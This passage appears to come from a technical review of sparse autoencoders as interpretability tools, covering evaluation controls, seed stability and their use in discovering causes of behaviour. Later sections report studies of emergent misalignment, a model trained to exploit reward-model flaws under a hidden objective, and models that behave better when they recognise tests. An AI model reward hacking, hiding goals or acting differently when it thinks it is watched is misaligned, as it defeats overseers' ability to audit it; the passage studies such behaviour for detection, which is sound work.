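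The KL term rewards an SAE for preserving the model's predictions, which it can do without capturing more of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end SAEs have large errors that hardly affect GPT-2's predictions at moderate lengths. They also found that pushing along an end-to-end SAE latent's direction generally changed the output less than it did for an ordinary SAE of similar sparsity. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test, the two end-to-end SAEs were worse than OpenAI's TopK SAE at changing a city's country without changing its continent.

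Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and trained small LoRA adapters so that the model would predict well from the reconstruction. This closed 30 to 55 per cent of the gap in loss for single Gemma Scope SAEs. The improvement was larger with several SAEs at once. With seven in Llama, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. The latents therefore describe the adapted model more completely, but they may not reveal more about how the original model works, because the adapted model may have learned to do without information that the original took from the error.

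Transcoders have not solved the problem either. Researchers contributing to Lindsey and colleagues' review fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 with Karvonen's method. This brought the predictions closer to the original model's, with KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20. But unexplained variance stayed at about 23 per cent, and the replacement score, which measures the share of influence that can be traced through latents, dropped slightly from 0.723 to 0.705.

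They also tried skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from the MLP's input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error but didn't generally improve the replacement score. The researchers suspect that the linear connection passes on errors from earlier layers. A lower error therefore doesn't by itself show that the latents, rather than some other component, account for more of the model's computation.

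Later work has extended the method to more models and to parts of the computation that transcoders leave out. Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) includes transcoders for the Gemma 3 models and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applied the completeness and replacement scores to 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. Both scores rose with conversation length, but the researchers don't yet know whether the latents explain more of the computation in long conversations or whether the scores behave differently there.

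An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns has a separate gap, because it doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Ameisen and colleagues' graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in the prompt but didn't show how the model selected 1945. No error node marked the missing step, so the replacement score would not have revealed it. The research group OpenMOSS has since added sparse attention units to transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia now displays the resulting graphs.

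## Whether trained latents differ from random or rerun ones

An edit can succeed even if the SAE has learned nothing about the model's own variables. A dictionary with 70,000 latents has enormously many combinations, and tests such as RAVEL use thousands of labelled swaps to train a mask that selects among them. With that much choice, some set of random directions might also make the model place Paris in Japan. If a random dictionary edits as well as a trained one, the success comes from the search and the size of the dictionary.

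Retraining the SAE from a different random start is another useful control, because a variable that the model uses should appear in both runs and an accident of training probably won't.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random kinds:

- A frozen-decoder SAE has random decoder directions that never change. Its encoder learns to make the best of them.
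- A soft-frozen SAE also starts with random directions. They can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- A frozen-encoder SAE has random encoder weights, so chance largely decides what each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tests, and an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL.

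| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels scored 0.90 on average for the trained SAE's latents and 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE's latents. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

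According to the paper's abstract, the controls match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single control matches trained SAEs on every test. The soft-frozen SAE is 13 points behind on probing with five latents, and the frozen decoder is 17 points behind on RAVEL.

Probing and label scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this, so the frozen encoder is the better control for those tests. It does clearly worse, but its best single latent still achieves more than 60 per cent of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. A large part of a good probing score can therefore come from having many latents to choose from.

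For editing, the decoder directions matter most. In single runs at an L0 of 160 or more, SAEs with frozen random decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, while trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. Random directions therefore improve on doing nothing, but by at most about half as much as trained SAEs do. Only the soft-frozen SAEs matched the trained ones, reaching 0.78 at an L0 of 320.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests at layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. Across all three settings, trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the controls in 20 of 30 comparisons on RAVEL and 21 of 30 on probing with one latent. With three runs per SAE, a test can easily miss a real difference. In the two added settings, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, so the controls did not need to score well to match them.

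None of these tests involves clamping a single latent and examining what the model writes, so they provide little evidence about edits like the Golden Gate clamp. Testing such an edit would require comparing it with clamping a latent from a random dictionary.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions are too close to random to represent real features. They calculate a probability below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. This rules out a soft-frozen direction that coincides with the feature, but a direction can still learn a lot without an exact match.

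Let $s$ be the random start and $f$ the direction of a feature, both of length 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions they are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1, since $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. It satisfies the constraint, yet its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, about 30 times what is typical for a random direction. The constraint leaves 36 per cent of the squared length free to learn. Pushing one unit along $d$ moves the activation 0.6 units along the feature and 0.8 units in a random direction, to which the model may respond only weakly.

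The researchers also tried stricter constraints. In the table, the frozen decoder's directions are drawn uniformly from the whole space, as are the soft-frozen decoder's initial directions. The share of a direction's squared length that training can change is 1 minus the square of the minimum cosine.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Free to learn | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
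| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| None (trained) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Letting training change a tenth of each decoder direction's squared length closes three quarters of the gap on RAVEL between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE, which is evidence that learned directions matter for editing. But beyond that point, RAVEL scores barely differ between a dictionary that could match the model's features and one whose directions are mostly noise, so a score of 0.72 can't show that the directions are accurate.

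The researchers reach a similar conclusion. They call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs" and recommend training the three controls alongside any new SAE design.

Chanin found a different fault in two other SAEBench tests, which zero latents and measure the effect on a classifier. One is the automated version of SHIFT, which removes a misleading cue. The other checks whether ablating the latents for one class, such as a profession, harms that class's classifier more than the others. With 500 latents ablated, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would wrongly imply that untrained SAEs are better. The SHIFT test sometimes showed the same decline with only 10 latents. This weakens the support that later versions of SHIFT gave the original experiment. The original result still stands because Marks and colleagues directly measured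 the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to compare an SAE's latents with, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions. About 20 features were active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0, then checked whether each feature had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it.

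When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 out of 3,200 for BatchTopK), but all three SAE types still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

The researchers then made a few features common and most of them rare, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE could therefore reconstruct its inputs well and still have no latent for a rare concept that someone wants to edit.

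The small number of dimensions makes this test hard, although the researchers regard it as easy because the features occur independently. A common rule of thumb is that recovering $k$ active items out of $n$ takes about $k \ln(n/k)$ dimensions, which here is $20 \ln 160 \approx 101$. The test has 100, so it is near the limit of what any sparse method can do. Interference is also stronger than in Gemma, because two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.1 in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304. TopK's success with equally common features shows that the task was possible, but the percentages may not hold for language models.

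The ranking was similar on *SynthSAEBench*, whose artificial features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest decoder direction was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three. With 100 active latents, TopK reached 0.83. But TopK SAEs trained on Gemma did not clearly outperform their frozen controls, so TopK's advantage on artificial data may not extend to real activations.

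### Interpretable latents in untrained models

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. A transformer with random weights has no learned variables for an SAE to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

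Labels for latents from the random versions of the largest model scored about as well as those from the trained version, but on the smallest model they scored lower. The researchers also replaced each token's embedding, its vector at the model's input, with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Label scores then fell to near chance, so the scoring method can give low scores to latents that respond to nothing in particular.

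A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input is already structured. Each word has a fixed embedding, and most words are rare. If the random layers preserve some of this structure, an SAE can find easily labeled latents for individual words. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

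So a latent can have a high label score even if it only reflects the input text. Changing such a latent's value in a random model couldn't produce sensible behaviour, because the model has none. Heap and colleagues do say that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. But a label score should be no more than a first filter for choosing latents to edit, and latents tied to single tokens need particular suspicion.

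### Training the same SAE twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

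For TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of latents were shared between training runs, compared with 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement between runs fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training.

Unmatched latents can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. A researcher who needs a latent for a specific concept may therefore find it in one run and not in the next. Labels and edits that refer to a latent by number don't carry over to a retrained SAE.

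Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that SAEs can match well across training runs if researchers choose the design and settings with agreement in mind. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions, which isn't comparable with the 42 per cent of latents that Paulo and Belrose counted as shared. They also used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's, trained them on the residual stream instead of an MLP, and picked the settings with the highest agreement for each design.

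Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent was active:

| Times active per million tokens | Matched pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This fits the artificial data, where SAEs mostly recovered the frequent features. Matched latents with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their labels from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.7 for the least similar directions to 8.3 for the most similar.

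The two groups disagree about which designs are stable. Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2 that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across reruns than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK to be the most consistent on Pythia-160M. They attribute the 30 per cent figure to standard SAEs, although it comes from TopK ones. The studies used different models, measures and ways of choosing settings, which may explain the conflict, but neither resolves it.

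Latents that differ between runs aren't necessarily wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, SAEs with 160 latents learned from data with 80 true features. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to those from other runs. An SAE with spare latents can represent the same feature in several slightly different ways, so two dictionaries could offer equally good edits through different latents. Testing this would require making the same edit with both dictionaries and comparing the outputs, rather than just comparing directions.

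Some of the disagreement may also come from stopping training too early. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 2.44 times the random level. On a layer of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of several sizes eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

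Korznikov and colleagues had seen something similar in a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma. After 5 per cent of training, the SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their random initial values. They suspect that SAEs achieve much of their performance without learning new directions.

Latents that recur across seeds are evidence against the strongest version of this idea. If two runs each kept 64 per cent of a direction's squared length in their own random start and put the other 36 per cent into the same learned feature, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.36. Latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more across runs have therefore probably moved further from their starts than the soft-frozen constraint allows. They are better candidates for the model's own variables than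 latents that appear only once, though a bias shared by both runs could also make them agree.

Agreement between SAEs is weaker evidence when they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope used the same seed, so some similarities between their dictionaries may come from that shared seed.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if SAEs trained with different seeds learned exactly the same latents, those latents could still change with dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

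One test of whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE and check whether reconstruction improves. On GPT-2 small, adding latents unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding latents that closely resembled existing ones made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same information twice. Reconstruction improved when these latents replaced the similar ones instead.

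Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem of merging concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this because only one latent is active at a time. Removing "blue" from the larger SAE then requires finding and ablating three latents instead of one, and each ablation also removes a shape.

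The researchers looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" describes each direction as a sum of about four items from a set of 2,304. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

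If these parts are real, clamping the Einstein latent also pushes the model towards Germany and astronomy, a side effect built into the direction. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general concepts captures. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task. That is sensible for steering but less satisfactory for a claim about the model's own variables, because which latent carries a concept then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

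### Directions that match but never activate

Studies of recovery and agreement mostly compare decoder directions, so they don't show whether a latent with the right direction is active at the right time. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this by ablation in a toy network that compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well. For each of these 22, a TopK SAE with 128 latents had a decoder direction with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

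For most of these matches, ablating the latent mainly affected its matched feature. When Bal presented a feature alone and ablated its latent, the median effect on that feature was 134 times the average effect on the others. But two of the 22 latents were never active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing, even though their directions matched almost perfectly (0.9997 and 0.9998).

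In both cases, the network had stored two features as an opposite pair, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, and the SAE had learned one direction for the pair. Since the encoder's values are never negative, the latent was active for one feature and zero for the other. Clamping it to a negative value produced the second feature, with an effect more than 200 times the average effect on the other features. These latents can control a feature without activating for it, so a monitor based on their activity would miss that feature completely.

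The abstract's much higher failure rate of up to 77 per cent, for a deliberately poor SAE, overstates the problem for good matches. That rate is based on 17 of 22 closest matches, only one of which had reached the 0.90 threshold. When Bal retrained the poor SAE with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed the threshold and 3 of their latents were never active. Each of these rates comes from a single small SAE.

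Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using difference-in-means directions for 83 concepts in place of known features. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine similarity to the concept's direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents was never active on its concept. Ablating a matched latent typically affected words for its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts. Seven latents at one layer are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a difference-in-means direction is only an estimate of a concept's true direction. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so the closest latent to a concept often had no special connection to it.

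## Using latents to find unexpected causes

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change and could collect the labelled examples that a probe or a difference-in-means direction requires. An SAE learns its dictionary without a chosen concept or labelled examples. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) therefore argues that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones.

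A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher can't say beforehand that it is the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may not know what makes news headlines popular. In earlier work led by Movva, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and labelled them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

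Peng and colleagues point out that once a latent has suggested a hypothesis, researchers can test it without the latent. For example, if the hypothesis is that surprise attracts readers, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and check. A latent that misses many surprising headlines can still lead to the right idea, whereas the same gaps would weaken any edit made with it. This is a good argument, but it only deals with false leads. The search won't find an important concept if the dictionary has no latent for it, and SAEs trained on artificial data mostly missed the rarer features.

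This division has exceptions on both sides. Latents worked well for Benchify and Rakuten on concepts chosen in advance, and Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts. An ordinary dense probe, meanwhile, was enough to reveal the misleading full stops in the ChatGPT dataset.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Finding out why a language model behaves strangely is hard because a latent can become more active along with a behaviour without causing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested whether latents caused emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI study got the same effect from bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on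 bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, and kept it fixed while they compared models:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers. For each latent, they calculated how much its average value had changed.
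2. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 in turn, adding its decoder direction at every token with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation.
4. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. They kept the ten most effective latents.
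5. They steered the misaligned models with these latents in the opposite direction, with the same limit on incoherence.

Adding the latents made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, activated on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and, in chats, on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Several others related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

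The toxic persona latent had only the tenth-largest increase in activity, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. The change in activity therefore narrowed the search but poorly predicted how much a latent would affect behaviour. Because the ten were the best of 1,000 on the same 44 prompts, their measured effect on the original model is probably somewhat inflated. The results in the opposite direction are reassuring because they come from different models.

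Another experiment helps explain why narrow training had such broad effects. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona latent, it predicted every set of bad advice better and almost every set of good advice worse. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore reduce the loss by strengthening the latent's direction, which also affects answers on other subjects. This is better evidence than steering alone that the latent plays a role in the model's own learning, though the experiment still added the direction artificially.

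The latent could also give early warning, because it was already more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. But the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, and some of these models gave misaligned answers, often close to incoherent. A monitor based on this latent alone could therefore miss bad behaviour that arises in other ways.

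No single latent reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did cause factual errors. The fine-tuned models showed different mixtures of these behaviours. The toxic persona latent is therefore a good candidate for a partial cause of emergent misalignment.

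Wang and colleagues say they made progress more quickly with SAEs than with simpler approaches, but they base this on experience rather than a measured comparison. They also describe their case as fairly easy, because they knew the behaviour in advance, could detect it automatically and had two closely related models to compare.

They also ran the search without the 44 prompts, using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Someone reading the labels might have noticed these latents before seeing any misaligned answers. But testing their effects still required a measure of misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show that SAEs can identify the causes of a problem nobody has noticed.

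### Causes that a search by activity can miss

Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activity increased, so they could miss a latent that affects the behaviour but becomes only slightly more active. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked latents by their estimated effect on particular answers instead. For a direction $d_j$ and an activation $x$ in the prompt, the estimate is

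$$\delta_j = -\left(g^\top d_j\right)\left((x-\bar{x})^\top d_j\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts and $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer. Suppose moving one unit along $d_j$ lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. Then $\delta_j$ is 0.6, which means the direction made the answer more likely. If the activation were at its average, the estimate would be zero, however strongly the direction could affect the answer. To focus on misalignment, Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted the estimate for an aligned answer to the same prompt.

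The study compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from a model fine-tuned on bad health advice. The top 100 latents by this measure included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activity. The result was the same for a second problem, a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. Both experiments compared the effects of steering with the typical effects of steering with random latents.

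The same latent ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation, and steering with it increased them by 53 and 40 per cent respectively. The latent responded to heated political argument. This connection was unexpected, but it also means the latent isn't specific to either behaviour. The formula doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so it would work with any list of directions. Here, the SAE contributes two million candidate directions that researchers can label.

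A search for latents that became more active also misses causes that fine-tuning weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes a search among the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. The latent with the largest fall was normally most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Turning it back up reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1 per cent.

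Many of the latents that restored good behaviour in this way did little to misalign the original model when the researchers turned them down. An experimenter who tested only the original model could have concluded that these latents had little to do with misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found persona latents in open models, using broadly the same comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and returned misaligned models to near their original rates. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. However, text on these themes was not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and they concluded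 that the structure of the responses or the phrasing of model-written text also matters. The latents' labels therefore describe only part of what makes a dataset harmful.

### Audits and system cards

Investigators auditing a model may not know which behaviour to look for. Anthropic simulated this in March 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes after being trained on text that described this as a way to raise the score.

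| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after 14 | Over 70 |

One researcher on team 1 made the discovery alone. They entered a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which latents were active, and one of those latents led them to training documents about the scoring flaws. Teams 1 and 2 had been a single team until this researcher found the answer on the first morning, so the difference between their times, 1.5 and 11 hours, shows how much the result depended on luck or skill.

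Team 1 didn't need to intervene on the latent, because the documents confirmed the lead. Anthropic's researchers later ran a simpler control, searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to the same sentence, and one of the relevant documents ranked 20th. The search failed on some other inputs for which latents worked, and the researchers concluded that they would need more blind trials to know how much interpretability methods help. When they later tried steering with the relevant latents, the size of the effect usually made sense, but the sign was often wrong, so turning up a latent for a behaviour could make it less likely.

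Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a more complete test. Researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. Latents for fake or fictional content were more active in the final version, which suggested that the model increasingly recognised these scenarios as tests. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, they steered against ten such latents on 100 prompts. For comparison, they used ten random latents of the same length and four directions, each the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as a description of a test and a description of a conversation.

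Without steering, the model said it might be in a test on more than 80 per cent of the prompts and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the chosen latents or prompt-based directions made it mention tests less often, and steering against some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8 or 9 per cent. Steering against random latents had a smaller effect on mentions of tests and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the content of the directions mattered, but it doesn't establish that latents are better than prompt-based directions, because the researchers didn't give the two kinds the same length.

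They also tested whether the latents helped explain the model's unsteered behaviour. For answers in which an earlier version of the model didn't mention a test, they used the latents' activity to predict which were misaligned. The predictions were better than chance but weak, and the latents explained only a small part of the variation. Steering had a clear effect, but the evidence that these latents strongly influence unsteered behaviour is much weaker. The model also usually said when it recognised a test, so researchers could have suspected this without the SAE.

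Anthropic has continued to use these methods. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card describes monitoring latents in cases where the model deceived by omission, which only observes their activity. It also describes further experiments that test causation by inhibiting candidate representations of test awareness. The outside summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used gradients to pick out causally important latents from a dictionary that included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Gradients estimate the effect of an edit without making it, so they are weaker evidence than an intervention.

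### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious problems later, they should already make something new possible. They were disappointed that SAEs didn't beat dense probes at detecting harmful requests, but they wouldn't have changed priorities for that alone. Other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and unlearning, and most successes against good baselines came from narrow or contrived tasks.

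They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They were still enthusiastic about using SAEs to investigate mysterious behaviour, and did not call them useless or ask others to stop working on them. They warned that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that researchers can fix. They considered Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging improvement, and wanted future work to focus more on the flaws that limit practical use and less on small gains in reconstruction and sparsity.

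Neel Nanda, a member of the team, explained the broader reasoning that December in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda (2025) argues that researchers should choose a goal that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use that task to check whether their methods help. His team still allows research driven by curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led anywhere. He says he learned little from the first half of 2024, when the team was improving SAEs on measures such as reconstruction.

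Nanda draws the same distinction as Peng and colleagues. He considers SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the concept is already known. He cites the Sonnet 4.5 experiments as a success for a simple method, subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. The system card supports his view of that method's value, but it also reports effects from latents.

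The pragmatic approach is hard to apply to discovery because the tasks that are easiest to score have known answers, and on those tasks labelled data tends to give other methods an advantage. Wang and colleagues became more optimistic about SAEs after a project in which they didn't know what they would find. A fair test of discovery needs many trials and an answer that the experimenter knows but the investigator doesn't, as in Anthropic's game. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours for this purpose, along with an AI agent that can use different sets of tools.

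### Replacing a latent once it has a name

Once a researcher has used a latent to identify a possible cause, they can collect examples with and without that cause and compute a difference-in-means direction. This direction will often work better than the latent for detection or control. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of methods for controlling a model's output language, in which difference-in-means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

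Controlling emergent misalignment didn't require an SAE either. Wang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a difference-in-means direction from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it improved many different misaligned models. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked, and after 35 training steps on secure code, a misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1 per cent of the time. The SAE added a connection between the misalignment and villains, sarcasm and jailbreaks, which a single difference vector doesn't provide.

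Replacing the latent also carries a risk, because the new direction represents whatever distinguishes the examples, and the researcher chose those examples to fit the latent's label. If the label is wrong, as it was for the latent that seemed to detect mathematical notation but tracked text length, the new direction will represent a different concept from the latent. It is therefore worth comparing the two before discarding the latent. If both change the same behaviour at similar strengths, that supports the label, and the researcher can use the simpler direction. If only the latent changes the behaviour, the researcher has found a cause but has probably mislabelled it.
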